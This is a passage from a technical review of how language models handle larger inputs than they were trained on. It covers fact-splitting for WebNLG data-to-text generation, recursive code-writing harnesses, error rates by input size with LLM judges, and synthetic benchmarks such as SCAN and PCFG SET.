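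Counting fails for predicates that never occurred in training, because all their weights are zero. The second version replaces the counts with a small neural network that takes the names of two predicates and estimates the probability that they belong in one sentence. It is trained on pairs that did and did not share a sentence in the training texts. Because the network uses the words in the names, it can make a reasonable guess about a new predicate whose name contains familiar words.

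Both versions depend on the matching in step 1, which goes wrong when a human text paraphrases a fact. The third version reduces this dependence with REINFORCE, a method that tries out random choices and makes the successful ones more likely. It starts from the trained network and samples a grouping from the network's probabilities. It then pairs the groups with the sentences of the human text and computes how probable T5 finds each sentence given its group. The reward is

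r = log p(text | sampled groups) − log p(text | random groups)

and training changes the network in proportion to r, so that groupings that beat a random one become more likely.

Xu and colleagues trained a separate T5 to write single sentences from groups of facts, but this lowered BLEU, so they went back to the ordinary T5, fine-tuned on whole inputs and whole texts. The systems with and without splitting therefore use the same kind of model and the same training data, and differ only in how they feed in the facts.

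### Why random splitting matters

As a control, Xu and colleagues also split inputs at random. For each input, they pick a number of groups between one and the number of facts, then assign each fact to a group at random. The table gives results on seen topics. The last two columns give the average number of groups, or of sentences for T5 on its own.

| System | OK-percent, k = 2 | OK-percent, k = 7 | BLEU, k = 2 | BLEU, k = 7 | Sentences or groups, k = 2 | Sentences or groups, k = 7 |
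|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 on the whole input | 43.87 | 78.27 | 52.54 | 65.01 | 1.07 | 1.38 |
| Random splitting | 69.00 | 82.39 | 53.27 | 54.77 | 2.04 | 2.04 |
| Splitting by counts | 74.97 | 79.30 | 53.40 | 64.77 | 2.05 | 1.13 |
| Splitting by neural network | 75.08 | 78.78 | 53.87 | 65.04 | 2.00 | 1.06 |
| Splitting with REINFORCE | 74.25 | 78.99 | 54.56 | 65.01 | 1.91 | 1.07 |

With k = 2, the learned methods raised OK-percent by about 31 points, to within a few points of T5 trained on everything. Random splitting alone raised it by 25 points. Because random splitting ignores which facts belong together, most of the gain must come from giving T5 fewer facts at a time. This suggests that T5 could already express small groups of facts and failed only when it received too many at once.

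The control even understates this. A random split of a five-fact input produces groups of at most two facts only about a third of the time, and one time in five it leaves all five facts together.

The learned groupings were also not much closer to human ones than random splits were at this threshold. Xu and colleagues measured agreement on a scale from 0 to 1, where two human groupings of the same input scored 0.70. With k = 2, the REINFORCE version scored 0.48 and random splitting scored 0.41. With k = 7, the scores were 0.64 and 0.36, so the network can learn human groupings but needs larger examples.

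Part of the 25-point gain comes from small groups being easier regardless of the training data (the size effect). Random splitting also raised OK-percent by 4 points for the T5 trained on every size. Subtracting these 4 points leaves about 21 that depend on the training threshold.

Splitting can also make up for a shortage of training data. When Xu and colleagues trained BART on a random 0.5% of a later release of WebNLG, the REINFORCE version raised OK-percent from 29.50 to 47.19. With 10% of the data, the gain was under 4 points.

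The count-based method did best on unseen topics because it had no useful counts for most new predicates and so gave each of those its own group, making about 2.6 groups per input. With k = 2 it scored 77.22, compared with 67.68 for T5 trained on every size and given the same inputs whole. But its texts were less like human ones, with a BLEU of 38.78 compared with 50.01.

Human ratings show the same trade-off. For 30 inputs with at least five triples, Xu and colleagues had people rate texts from models trained with k = 2, on a scale from 0 (bad) to 2 (good):

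| System | Grammar | Repetition | Hallucination | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 on the whole input | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.13 |
| Random splitting | 2.0 | 1.17 | 1.8 | 1.17 |
| Splitting with REINFORCE | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.93 | 1.67 |

A text got 0 for omission if it missed more than one fact, so T5's average of 0.13 means that nearly all its texts missed more than one. Splitting the inputs fixed most of these omissions but made the texts repetitive. The text about the town of Attica, Indiana, has five sentences for five facts, and four of the sentences begin with the town's name. T5 writes each sentence without access to the others, so it has no basis for replacing the name with "it" or "the town".

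The method is slightly less practical than it appears, because Xu and colleagues chose the minimum weight for a group using validation data with inputs of every size. Someone with only small examples would have to guess this weight.

### Models that write the splitting program

Xu and colleagues fixed the splitting procedure in advance, but in newer systems the language model writes a program that splits the input. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Kraska and Khattab describe a design in which the model never receives the whole input directly. A surrounding program, called a harness, stores the input as a variable in a Python session and tells the model how long the input is and how it begins. The model writes code to search or split the input, and the harness runs the code and returns a shortened version of the printed output. This repeats until the model submits an answer. The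 code can also call a language model on any piece of the input, for example once for every page.

Splitting large inputs at test time helped even without training. In one test, OOLONG-Pairs, the model has to categorise each question in a list from different users, then find all pairs of users who meet some condition. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 when it received the list directly. It scored 43.9 when it could write code but not call a model on pieces of the list, and 58.0 when it could do both. Letting those calls split their own inputs further, up to three levels deep, raised the score to 76.0.

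*Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce the results with two open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, in which deeper recursion led to redundant calls, badly formatted answers and much higher running times and token use.

In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (November 2026), Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab trained Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba with 30 billion parameters, inside such a harness on short inputs only. They used reinforcement learning on a mixture of six tasks. They gave the same training to the plain model, which receives the whole input, and to the model in a harness that lets it write code but not call a model on pieces of the input. The table gives scores from 0 to 1 on the long test inputs, before and after training.

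| Task | Training inputs (tokens) | Test inputs (tokens) | Plain model | Code only | Recursive harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRCRv2 | 32K–64K | 2M–4M | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.00 → 0.56 | 0.02 → 0.88 |
| GraphWalks | up to 128K | 256K–1M | 0.08 → 0.08 | 0.14 → 0.84 | 0.30 → 0.98 |
| OOLONG | 32K | 256K | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.14 → 0.00 | 0.32 → 0.60 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 8K | 32K | 0.24 → 0.28 | 0.10 → 0.34 | 0.18 → 0.75 |
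| Ada-LEval | 8K | 128K | 0.28 → 0.36 | 0.16 → 0.32 | 0.24 → 0.46 |
| LongBench-Pro | 32K | 256K | 0.30 → 0.37 | 0.11 → 0.28 | 0.26 → 0.40 |

Each MRCRv2 input is a long conversation with several nearly identical requests, and the model has to reproduce the reply to one of them. The training inputs had two such requests and the test inputs had eight. The comparison with the plain model is not very informative on MRCRv2, because inputs of two to four million tokens far exceed the 262,000 that the model normally accepts. OOLONG is a fairer comparison because its test inputs roughly fit. On OOLONG, the plain model didn't improve, while the score with the recursive harness nearly doubled. Most of the test sets have only 50 inputs, so differences of less than about 10 points could be chance.

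### Whether the model or the program generalises

The MRCRv2 result is the most striking, but the model's calls to itself explain little of it. With the recursive harness, the model made almost no calls on pieces of the input. It wrote code that found the right passage, and such code works as well on four million tokens as on forty thousand. The recursive harness's higher score, 0.88 against 0.56 for the code-only harness, must therefore have another cause. One possibility is that the recursive harness cuts off long printed output, while the code-only harness lets it fill the model's context.

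The approach used on OOLONG is closer to the method of Xu and colleagues, because code alone can't categorise the questions. In a training run shown by Zhang and colleagues, the input had 787 questions. The model wrote a program that sent them to the model in batches of 20 and counted the labels that came back, which took 41 calls. In a test run with 6,374 questions, nearly the same program made 321 calls. The number of data units grew eightfold, but no call had to label more than 20.

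Training on OOLONG raised the accuracy of the model's individual question labels only slightly, from 81.7% to 83.7% on the long inputs. As with random splitting, the model could already do the small pieces, and it learned to divide the work. At 83.7% accuracy, it still mislabels about 1,000 of 6,374 questions, which is enough to reverse a close comparison between two categories and may partly explain why the score stopped at 0.60.

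In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish the model's role from the program's more clearly. They trained the same small network in two ways on the same nested arithmetic expressions, with answers from 0 to 9. One version could use all the working written so far. The other could use only the current subproblem, and a program passed each answer back to the calculation that needed it. No training example had more than 595 tokens of working.

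| Length of the working, as a multiple of 595 tokens | Full working visible | Only the current subproblem visible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1.0 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1.0–1.25 | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.25–1.5 | 24.5% | 99.3% |
| 1.5–2.0 | 14.2% | 99.6% |
| 3.0–5.0 | 10.1% | 92.4% |
| over 5.0 | 9.7% | 76.4% |

With the full working visible, accuracy fell to about the level of guessing before the working was twice as long as in training. Yang and colleagues attribute this to patterns in the full working that predict the answer in training but not elsewhere. They planted such a pattern by making a value from deep inside the calculation equal the final answer in every training example, and the network learned to copy that value. On test examples without the pattern, it copied the value 93% of the time and was right 7% of the time. The version that could use only the current subproblem was right 87% of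 the time.

They also prove that a model that is right on every subproblem in training is right on any calculation made up of those subproblems, however long. The proof assumes that the correct next step depends only on the current subproblem and that the model uses nothing else. It doesn't cover new subproblems, and accuracy dropped to 76.4% on the longest calculations, where some subproblems were longer than any in training. Both versions learned from examples that marked where each subproblem began and ended, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model can find a good way to split a calculation.

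So the system as a whole handles larger inputs, but the network inside it mostly doesn't have to. In the Qwen3-30B experiments, the success still came partly from what the model learned. The untrained model scored 0.02 on MRCRv2 with the same harness, and it had to learn which program to write. The prompt also gave it detailed instructions about planning and dividing the work. When Zhang and colleagues left these out, the results stayed much the same on the other five tasks, but on MRCRv2 the model learned a method that failed on the long inputs.

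### Where splitting fails

A poor way of dividing the work carries over to larger inputs just as a good one does. Zhang and colleagues also trained the model in Pi, a harness for coding agents in which the model requests help from other copies of itself one message at a time. On OOLONG-Pairs, the model asked a single helper to label all the questions. The helper labelled 67 of 188 in a training example, which scored 0.03, and 103 of 787 in a test example, which scored 0.004. Giving one call too many items also caused the omissions in WebNLG, which were much smaller.

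In another case, on OOLONG, the model prompted a helper to count the labels with a shell command, although the labels aren't in the file. It got the same two numbers, 12 and 1, for an input of 787 questions and for one of 6,374. The answer based on them happened to be right for the smaller input and was wrong for the larger one.

The skill also transfers poorly to tasks that need a different kind of splitting. On eight other sets of long tasks, training on the six short ones raised Qwen3-30B's average in the recursive harness from 15.3 to 22.3 out of 100, just below the 22.6 that the untrained model scored without the harness. A newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, did much better in the harness than without it (46.1 against 30.5), but the same training added only 2.4 points.

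None of these tasks is data-to-text generation. A program can assemble the exact answer when the task is counting labels or finding a passage, but a text assembled from separately written sentences can be complete and still read badly.

Splitting also requires the model to be reliable on the pieces. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on synthetic tasks, then picked 87 test tasks that the fine-tuned model solved 97.5% of the time and gave it four of them in a row. If the tasks didn't interfere with one another, it should have solved all four about 90% of the time, but it did so only 55.2% of the time. Instructing it to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of itself lowered this to 47.2%, while training it to do so raised it to 77.5%. The original Qwen3.8-27B solved only 57.7% of the single tasks, and the same training in handing over tasks lowered its rate of solving all four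 from 19.3% to 9.9%.

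## Errors by input size when training had no size limit

A model fine-tuned on inputs of every size still makes more mistakes on larger ones. Knowing how large this effect is on its own helps in interpreting tests on inputs larger than any seen in training.

### Fine-tuned and prompted models on WebNLG

The most detailed recent figures come from Priyanka and colleagues. They fine-tuned T5-large and T5-Gemma2 on the full 2017 WebNLG training set, which covers every input size in the test set. They compared these two models with four that they prompted without fine-tuning: GPT-5 mini, Google's Gemma-4-31B, IBM's Granite-4.2-30B and Nvidia's 550-billion-parameter Nemotron-3-Ultra. Each prompt contained instructions and the three training examples most similar to the input.

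Two other language models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, acted as judges. For each triple, the judge decided whether the text described it. It also answered three questions about the whole text: whether the input supported every stated fact, whether the names and values were right, and whether the relations were right. An output had a faithfulness failure if any of these three answers was no.

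According to DeepSeek, the share of T5-large outputs with a missing triple rose from 3% for inputs of one or two triples to 27% for inputs of four or more. The figures for T5-Gemma2 were the same. This table gives the percentage of outputs missing at least one triple, as judged by DeepSeek:

| Triples | Inputs | T5-large | T5-Gemma2 | Gemma-4 | Granite-4.2 | GPT-5 mini | Nemotron-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
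| 1 | 454 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 349 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 386 | 13.2 | 14.0 | 2.8 | 5.2 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 363 | 22.3 | 20.1 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 265 | 34.3 | 35.5 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 5.3 | 6.8 |
| 6 or 7 | 45 | 28.9 | 40.0 | 2.2 | 8.9 | 2.2 | 6.7 |

Between the same two groups of inputs, the share of T5-large outputs with a faithfulness failure rose from 8% to 26%, and the share for T5-Gemma2 rose from 9% to 38%. By number of triples, the percentages were:

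| Triples | T5-large | T5-Gemma2 | Gemma-4 | Granite-4.2 | GPT-5 mini | Nemotron-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 12.6 | 14.6 | 4.9 | 8.0 | 4.3 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 21.5 | 27.2 | 6.0 | 12.4 | 10.1 | 10.6 |
| 4 | 23.7 | 34.2 | 5.5 | 12.1 | 11.8 | 11.3 |
| 5 | 30.9 | 40.0 | 5.3 | 13.2 | 11.3 | 12.5 |
| 6 or 7 | 22.2 | 55.6 | 2.2 | 17.8 | 20.0 | 8.9 |

GLM flagged fewer errors but showed the same contrast between fine-tuned and prompted models. At five triples, it flagged a missing triple in 30% of each fine-tuned model's outputs and in 1% to 3% of each prompted model's outputs.

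The last row of each table covers only 45 inputs, so it is weak evidence. T5-large seems to improve from five triples to six or seven, but the 28.9% is 13 of the 45 outputs and has a standard error of about 7 points. The largest WebNLG inputs also come from only a few topics, and those topics may be easier than the rest.

Priyanka and colleagues also tested the models on DART, a larger dataset that includes WebNLG and E2E examples as well as facts from Wikipedia tables, but they don't report those results by input size. Measured using DeepSeek, T5-large outputs omitted about 5% of the triples on average, T5-Gemma2 outputs 9% and the prompted models' outputs 1%.

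### Error rates per triple

As with OK-percent, part of the rise is simple arithmetic, because more facts mean more chances to leave one out. If a model misses each triple independently with probability p, the share of outputs with n triples that miss at least one is

f = 1 − (1 − p)^n

and solving for p gives the rate per triple, p = 1 − (1 − f)^(1/n).

T5-large gets worse at each triple as the input grows. Its rate of misses per triple is 0.9%, 2.7%, 4.6%, 6.1% and 8.1% for inputs of one to five triples. If it had stayed at the two-triple rate of 2.7%, 13% of the outputs for five triples would have missed something, instead of 34%. T5-Gemma2 has nearly the same rates.

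In the prompted models, the rate of missed facts per triple rises little beyond two triples. Averaged over the four models, it is 1.0%, 1.2%, 1.0% and 1.3% for inputs of two, three, four and five triples. Their outputs for five triples miss a fact about three times as often as their outputs for two. About two-thirds of that increase comes from having more facts to miss, and the rest comes from the slightly higher rate per triple.

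The independence assumption seems close enough. The T5-large rates together imply that an average output misses 4.1% of its triples, compared with 4.4% based on DeepSeek's judgments of individual triples.

It isn't clear why the fine-tuned models make more errors per triple on larger inputs, even though they trained on every size. One possible reason is that large inputs are rarer in training, as fewer than a fifth of the 2017 training examples have five or more triples. Model size may also matter, since T5-large has under a billion parameters and T5-Gemma2 about eight billion, while the prompted models whose sizes are public have at least 30 billion. Priyanka and colleagues didn't fine-tune any of the models they prompted, so the tables can't show whether fine-tuning makes the size effect steeper. The test set also includes topics absent from the training set. If those topics are more common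 among inputs of four or five triples, they would account for part of the rise.

The three examples in each prompt may have helped the prompted models. In a preliminary experiment with GPT-5 mini, Priyanka and colleagues chose examples with about the same number of triples as the input, but the results were no better than when they chose examples by similarity alone.

### How far to trust the judges

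To check the judges, one researcher annotated the outputs of T5-large and Nemotron-3-Ultra for 110 inputs. A second researcher then reviewed every failure that the first researcher or the judges reported. The second researcher could read the judges' explanations, which may have biased the final labels towards the judges' verdicts.

The judges detected most omissions. The researchers found a missing triple in 11 T5-large outputs, mostly for inputs of four or more triples, and in one Nemotron output. DeepSeek detected ten of the 11 and GLM nine, and both detected the one from Nemotron. DeepSeek also flagged six other T5-large outputs, in which the text expressed triples wrongly or incompletely. The omission rates above are therefore probably somewhat too high, but they do roughly measure omissions.

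The faithfulness rates are much less reliable for the prompted models. The researchers found failures in 14 T5-large outputs and nine Nemotron outputs, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the T5-large failures were garbled names or wrong relations. All nine Nemotron failures were unsupported elaborations, meaning plausible details that the input doesn't contain. T5-large had three of these too, and the judges caught only one of the 12 across both models. DeepSeek flagged six Nemotron outputs, and the researchers agreed with one.

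If Nemotron is typical, most of the faithfulness failures in the table for prompted models are false alarms, and most of the real failures are missing from it. Reported failures could rise with input size just because a longer text gives the judge more to flag. Priyanka and colleagues expect unsupported elaboration to increase on larger inputs, but their judges can't detect it well enough to test this.

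The choice of judge can change the apparent effect of input size a lot. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) prompted nine open-weight models with one to nine triples about Czech and Slovak topics. Some inputs were true, some had names and values swapped at random, and some were about invented people and places. Each model wrote 11,388 texts in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, and two judges rated their faithfulness from 1 to 5.

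| Model | Judge | 1 triple | 2–3 triples | 4–9 triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Kimi K3 | 4.95 | 4.96 | 4.96 |
| gpt-oss-120b | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.95 | 4.75 | 4.66 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Kimi K3 | 4.94 | 4.93 | 4.93 |
| Gemma-4-31B | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.92 | 4.64 | 4.52 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Kimi K3 | 3.69 | 3.44 | 3.25 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.78 | 3.35 | 3.12 |
| All nine models | Kimi K3 | 4.53 | 4.45 | 4.36 |
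| All nine models | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4.56 | 4.24 | 4.10 |

Across all nine models, scores fall nearly three times as much from one triple to four or more when DeepSeek is the judge as when Kimi is. Kochelka and colleagues rated 108 outputs themselves after they finished adjusting the judges' instructions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, Kimi's ratings agreed with theirs at 0.71 and DeepSeek's at 0.35. If Kimi's ratings are right, input size has almost no effect on two of the strongest models up to nine triples, but it clearly affects a small model such as Qwen3-1.7B.

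These averages hide some differences because they group inputs of four to nine triples together and pool all four languages. The small models often failed to write Upper Sorbian at all and scored close to 1 in that language whatever the input size, which leaves less room for size to affect the scores.

### BLEU by input size in diffusion models

Wang, Devasier and Li (2026), in *What Gets Unmasked First*, tested a different kind of model on WebNLG. A diffusion language model starts with an output made entirely of blanks and fills them in over many steps, in whatever order it is most confident about. The model they studied most, LLaDA, has eight billion parameters. They also built Graph-LLaDA, which adds a small network that encodes the triples as a graph. This table gives BLEU, on a scale of 0 to 100, for the 1,779 test inputs in the 2020 release:

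| Triples | Inputs | LLaDA, prompted | LLaDA, fine-tuned | Graph-LLaDA, fine-tuned | Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | Llama 3.3 70B, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 369 | 62.4 | 63.7 | 68.4 | 59.0 | 64.4 |
| 2 | 349 | 55.2 | 57.1 | 60.3 | 49.9 | 58.8 |
| 3 | 350 | 44.2 | 54.2 | 58.0 | 46.3 | 54.7 |
| 4 | 305 | 36.1 | 52.6 | 55.8 | 42.4 | 50.4 |
| 5 | 213 | 32.5 | 51.9 | 51.8 | 41.5 | 47.3 |
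| 6 | 114 | 37.8 | 50.8 | 47.7 | 38.3 | 43.6 |
| 7 | 79 | 40.1 | 50.2 | 51.7 | 40.9 | 43.4 |

Here performance drops less on large inputs for the fine-tuned models than for the prompted ones, the reverse of what Priyanka and colleagues found. Fine-tuning LLaDA cut the performance gap between its best and worst input sizes from 30 points to 13.

The two results don't necessarily conflict, because BLEU measures similarity to human texts, not the number of facts covered. Seven facts can be ordered in 5,040 ways, compared with two ways for two facts, so a complete text about seven facts has many more ways to differ from the references. Fine-tuning teaches a model how the dataset's writers usually order facts and divide them into sentences. The prompt also asked for a single sentence, which suits one fact much better than seven. A model that follows this instruction will get a lower BLEU score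 on large inputs even if it covers every fact.

Fine-tuning also made LLaDA fill in full stops and end markers too early. Before fine-tuning, it had placed 61% of the content by the time it placed the first full stop, and afterwards only 18%. Placing these tokens early fixed the length of the text in advance, so facts that didn't fit could get lost. Wang and colleagues corrected this by multiplying the model's confidence in these tokens by a constant below 1, so that it placed them later. With a constant of 0.5, BLEU over all sizes rose from 44.3 to 53.7 in their main results, though another of their tables gives 47.2 for what appears to be the same setting.

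The fine-tuned scores in the table above include this correction. Wang and colleagues don't give scores by size without it, so the 13-point range may understate how much an ordinary fine-tuned LLaDA's score would drop on large inputs. They also ran each experiment only once.

### Number of items and number of tokens

These results do not show whether the errors come from having more facts or more text. To separate the two, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, gave 16 prompted models between 2 and 2,000 items at once. The eight tasks included counting the positive film reviews in a list, counting the odd numbers, and solving a series of sums and adding up the answers. The model had to return the exact total.

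To make sure that the items were easy on their own, they first gave nine of the models up to 2,500 items per task, one at a time, and kept only the items that all nine got right. Between 88% and nearly 100% of the items passed, depending on the task. They also dropped three tasks and two models that did badly on single items. The other seven models in the main test were not used in this filtering, but they were mostly the stronger ones.

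As the number of items grew, success rates fell slowly at first and then sharply. With fewer than 50 items, the average success rate was above 60% on every task except arithmetic. With 1,000 items, no model got more than 40% of the totals right, and with 2,000 none reached 20%. Averaged over all tasks and counts, GPT-5 did best at 82% and Gemini 2.5 Flash worst at 38%. Shuffling the items made little difference.

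A collapse like this can happen even if the model gets no worse at each item. If it got each item right 99.9% of the time and a single mistake made the total wrong, it would get the total right 95% of the time with 50 items, 37% with 1,000 and 14% with 2,000. Chen and colleagues found roughly this pattern.

Another version of the test shows that a small error rate per item explains only part of the failures, at least for some models. Twelve of the models had to answer for each item before giving the total. At an error rate of 0.1%, even a run of 2,000 items would contain only about two mistakes. Runs with mistakes contained 117 on average for Grok 4 Fast and 54 for Llama 3.3, but only five or six for Gemini 2.5 Flash. So some models break down on long lists, while others make just enough mistakes to get the total wrong. Models also got totals wrong after answering every item correctly.

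In 171 of the 4,620 runs, the model skipped some items, nearly always when the input had 500 or more. It suggested working in batches in only 27 of those 171 runs. At 2,000 items, the researchers' program couldn't read the format of almost 30% of the outputs. The limit of 20,000 output tokens may have contributed, since 2,000 numbered answers use up much of it.

To compare the effect of length with that of item count, Chen and colleagues added irrelevant sentences such as "The grass is green. The sky is blue." to every item, which raised the average item length from about 136 tokens to 326. With the same number of items, success rates stayed about the same, wherever in the item the filler went. Even lengthening a list of 200 items from about 27,000 tokens to 65,000 had little effect on success rates.

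Rank correlations measure how consistently one quantity falls as another rises. Success had a rank correlation of −0.61 with the number of items and −0.37 with the total number of tokens. With the number of items held fixed, the correlation with tokens was close to zero at every count, even with added sets made up of the longest and shortest items.

The padding test is better evidence than the difference between −0.61 and −0.37. The tasks differ greatly in item length, from a single number to a news article averaging 371 words. They also differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to length, which can weaken the overall correlation with tokens. Padding avoids this problem by comparing the same items with and without filler.

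### When length alone does harm

Extra tokens can lower accuracy. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) lengthened short problems by inserting filler between the information and the question. When multiple-choice questions were extended to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite the problem word for word in 970 of 1,000 cases, but its accuracy fell by 24%. Accuracy also fell when the filler was only blank space.

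The effect varied a lot between models. With up to 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 points on any of four tasks, and a Gemini model got better at maths problems. Claude 3.5 lost 68 points on the multiple-choice questions but only about 5 on coding.

Du and colleagues put a single block of filler between the question and the information needed to answer it, whereas Chen and colleagues put the instructions first and spread the filler over the items. Chen and colleagues also used newer models and, as they acknowledge, didn't test extremely long inputs. Their result therefore supports the narrower conclusion that, for these models and counting tasks, doubling the text matters much less than doubling the items.

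This kind of length effect is unlikely to explain the omissions on WebNLG, because seven triples take up a few hundred tokens at most, while Du and colleagues added thousands.

### More documents in the same amount of text

Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025), in *More Documents, Same Length*, varied the number of documents while keeping the number of tokens fixed. They used 2,417 questions that each come with 20 paragraphs from Wikipedia. Two to four of the paragraphs contain the answer, and the others are on related topics but don't help. To vary the number of documents, they removed some of the unhelpful paragraphs and lengthened the remaining ones with more text from the same articles, while keeping the useful information in roughly the same position.

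The experiment covered a small and a large model from each of the Llama 3.1, Qwen2 and Gemma 2 families. Most models scored 5% to 10% better with fewer documents, but Qwen2 did about equally well with any number.

The number of documents can't be the whole cause. When Levy and colleagues used random Wikipedia paragraphs as the unhelpful documents, the large models did better with more documents. The harm seems to come from having many items that are easy to confuse with the useful ones. The experiment also didn't vary the count alone, because removing a related paragraph and lengthening another changes what the distracting text is about.

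Data-to-text inputs resemble the related paragraphs more than the random ones, since their facts are usually about the same person or place. But a model describing a set of triples has to use all of them, whereas it can ignore most of the documents when answering a question. The counting tasks are closer in this respect, although they require only a total, not a text.

### What pretraining may have contained

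The largest input size seen in training is unknown for all of the prompted models. Their pretraining data may have included lists of 2,000 items to count or questions with 20 documents attached, and the experiments didn't control for this. A failure at 2,000 items could come from the number of items itself or from a lack of similar inputs in training. These studies therefore show that input size affects errors, but they don't show that models fail to extrapolate beyond the sizes in training. Kochelka and colleagues used invented facts, which prevent a model from relying on memorised ones, but the model could still have trained on many texts that state nine facts in a row.

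The T5-large results are easier to interpret because the model's fine-tuning data covered every input size in the test. The model missed a triple in about a third of its outputs for five-triple inputs, and unseen sizes can't be the reason. If someone had trained it on inputs of at most three triples and found the same error rate, that limit would have looked like the obvious cause without a comparison like Xu and Wang's.

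## Synthetic tasks with exact answers

On WebNLG, pretraining, differences in topic and unreliable judges make it hard to isolate the effect of input size. Researchers can avoid these problems by generating inputs and outputs from a small set of rules. They can then make inputs of any size, each with one known correct answer, and make sure that every word in the test also occurs in training, so a model's failure can't be due to an unknown word or an unreliable score.

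The drawback is that an artificial input may not grow in the way a list of facts does.

### Three ways an input can grow

An input can grow by gaining items that a model can describe independently of each other. If someone added Elliot See's nationality to the five facts about him, a model could describe the nationality correctly even if it got the other five facts wrong.

An input can also have deeper nesting, with one item inside another. "Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced" has a clause inside a clause, and "Emma said that Noah knew that Lucas saw that the cat danced" goes one level deeper.

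Finally, an input can require more steps, each using the result of an earlier one. To work out 2 × (3 + (8 − 5)), you have to start with 8 − 5, and a mistake there makes the final answer wrong.

A larger set of facts mostly means more items at the same level. WebNLG inputs allow some nesting, as with See's university and the system it belongs to. The facts aren't fully independent, because the writer has to order and group them, but no fact has to be computed from another. The best-known artificial tests mostly involve nesting or multiple steps, so their results only partly apply to data-to-text generation.

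### The early tests

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, in which a network translates commands such as "jump left" into sequences of actions. *Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) introduced PCFG SET, in which a network applies editing operations to strings of symbols. In *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020), networks translate English sentences into logical formulas.

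None of these networks was pretrained. Many were recurrent networks, which process a sequence one token at a time and keep a running summary. The two later studies also tested the Transformer, the design behind T5, Llama and nearly all current language models. An output counted as correct only if every token was right.

| | SCAN | PCFG SET | COGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What grows | Actions in the output | Operations in the input | Depth of nesting |
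| Largest size in training | 22 | 8 | 2 |
| Sizes in the test | 24–48 | 9–35 | 3–12 |
| Training examples | 16,990 | About 81,000 | 24,155 |
| Test examples | 3,920 | About 11,000 | 2,000 |
| Accuracy on larger sizes | Up to 20.8% | 30–50% | 0–1% |
| Accuracy on an ordinary test set | Up to 99.8% | 79–92% | 96–99% |

These old scores are a poor guide to current models. For example, the rules of SCAN fit into a short program that a current model could write. The tests still provide evidence about what a network learns from small examples alone.

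### SCAN: long outputs from short commands

One of the test commands in SCAN is "jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice". It breaks down as follows:

- "Jump around left" means turning left and jumping, four times over, which makes 8 actions. "Twice" doubles this to 16.
- "Walk opposite right" means turning right twice and then walking, which makes 3 actions. "Thrice" triples this to 9.
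- "And" puts the two sequences together, for a total of 25.

Both halves of the command occur in training, but never together, and no training command needs more than 22 actions. Lake and Baroni tried 180 network designs, and the best one got 20.8% of the test commands right. The design that did best across all their experiments got 13.8%, and its accuracy dropped sharply between 25 and 26 actions.

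SCAN tests longer outputs rather than larger inputs. Commands have at most nine words in both training and test. For example, "jump around left thrice" has four words but requires 24 actions.

The split also mixes length with new combinations. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) points out that about 80% of the test commands contain a verb followed by "around left thrice" or "around right thrice". Any such phrase alone takes 24 actions, so it never occurs in training. A network that failed all of these commands and solved all the others would score about 20%. The low scores therefore reflect poor systematicity as well as poor productivity, and the split can't show how much each contributes.

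### PCFG SET: separating size from lack of practice

A typical PCFG SET input is "append swap F G H , repeat I J". "Swap" exchanges the first and last symbols, which gives H G F. "Repeat" gives I J I J, and "append" joins the two results into H G F I J I J. Hupkes and colleagues adjusted their generator so that the inputs' lengths and depths matched those of English sentences in a translation corpus. They also never reused a string of symbols as a starting argument, which made memorising answers less useful.

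After training on inputs with at most eight operations, the recurrent network got 30% of the larger inputs right, a convolutional network got 31% and the Transformer got 50%. Part of the drop from their scores on ordinary inputs is the size effect, since larger inputs have more operations to get wrong. The Transformer scored 92% on ordinary inputs, which average 5.1 operations, so it gets about 1.6% of operations wrong if errors are independent. At that rate it would have scored about 83% on the larger inputs, which average 11.5 operations. This estimate is rough because some operations are harder than others.

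Like Xu and Wang, Hupkes and colleagues compared networks trained with and without large inputs. Both training sets had roughly the same number of examples. For any given number of operations, the Transformer did worse if it had trained only on small inputs. The recurrent and convolutional networks did about equally badly either way.

Hupkes and colleagues conclude that all three networks struggle to generalise to longer inputs, but the evidence is good only for the Transformer. The other two look worse after training on small inputs when the results are broken down by length in tokens or by depth. That comparison is less fair because every input in the productivity test has at least nine operations, while an ordinary test input of the same length may have fewer.

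A small gap can therefore mean that a network does badly on large inputs regardless of its training data. It can also mean that the comparison set had few large inputs, as in Xu and Wang's E2E data at high thresholds. Only about 12% of the ordinary PCFG SET inputs had nine or more operations.

### COGS: is the problem depth or length?

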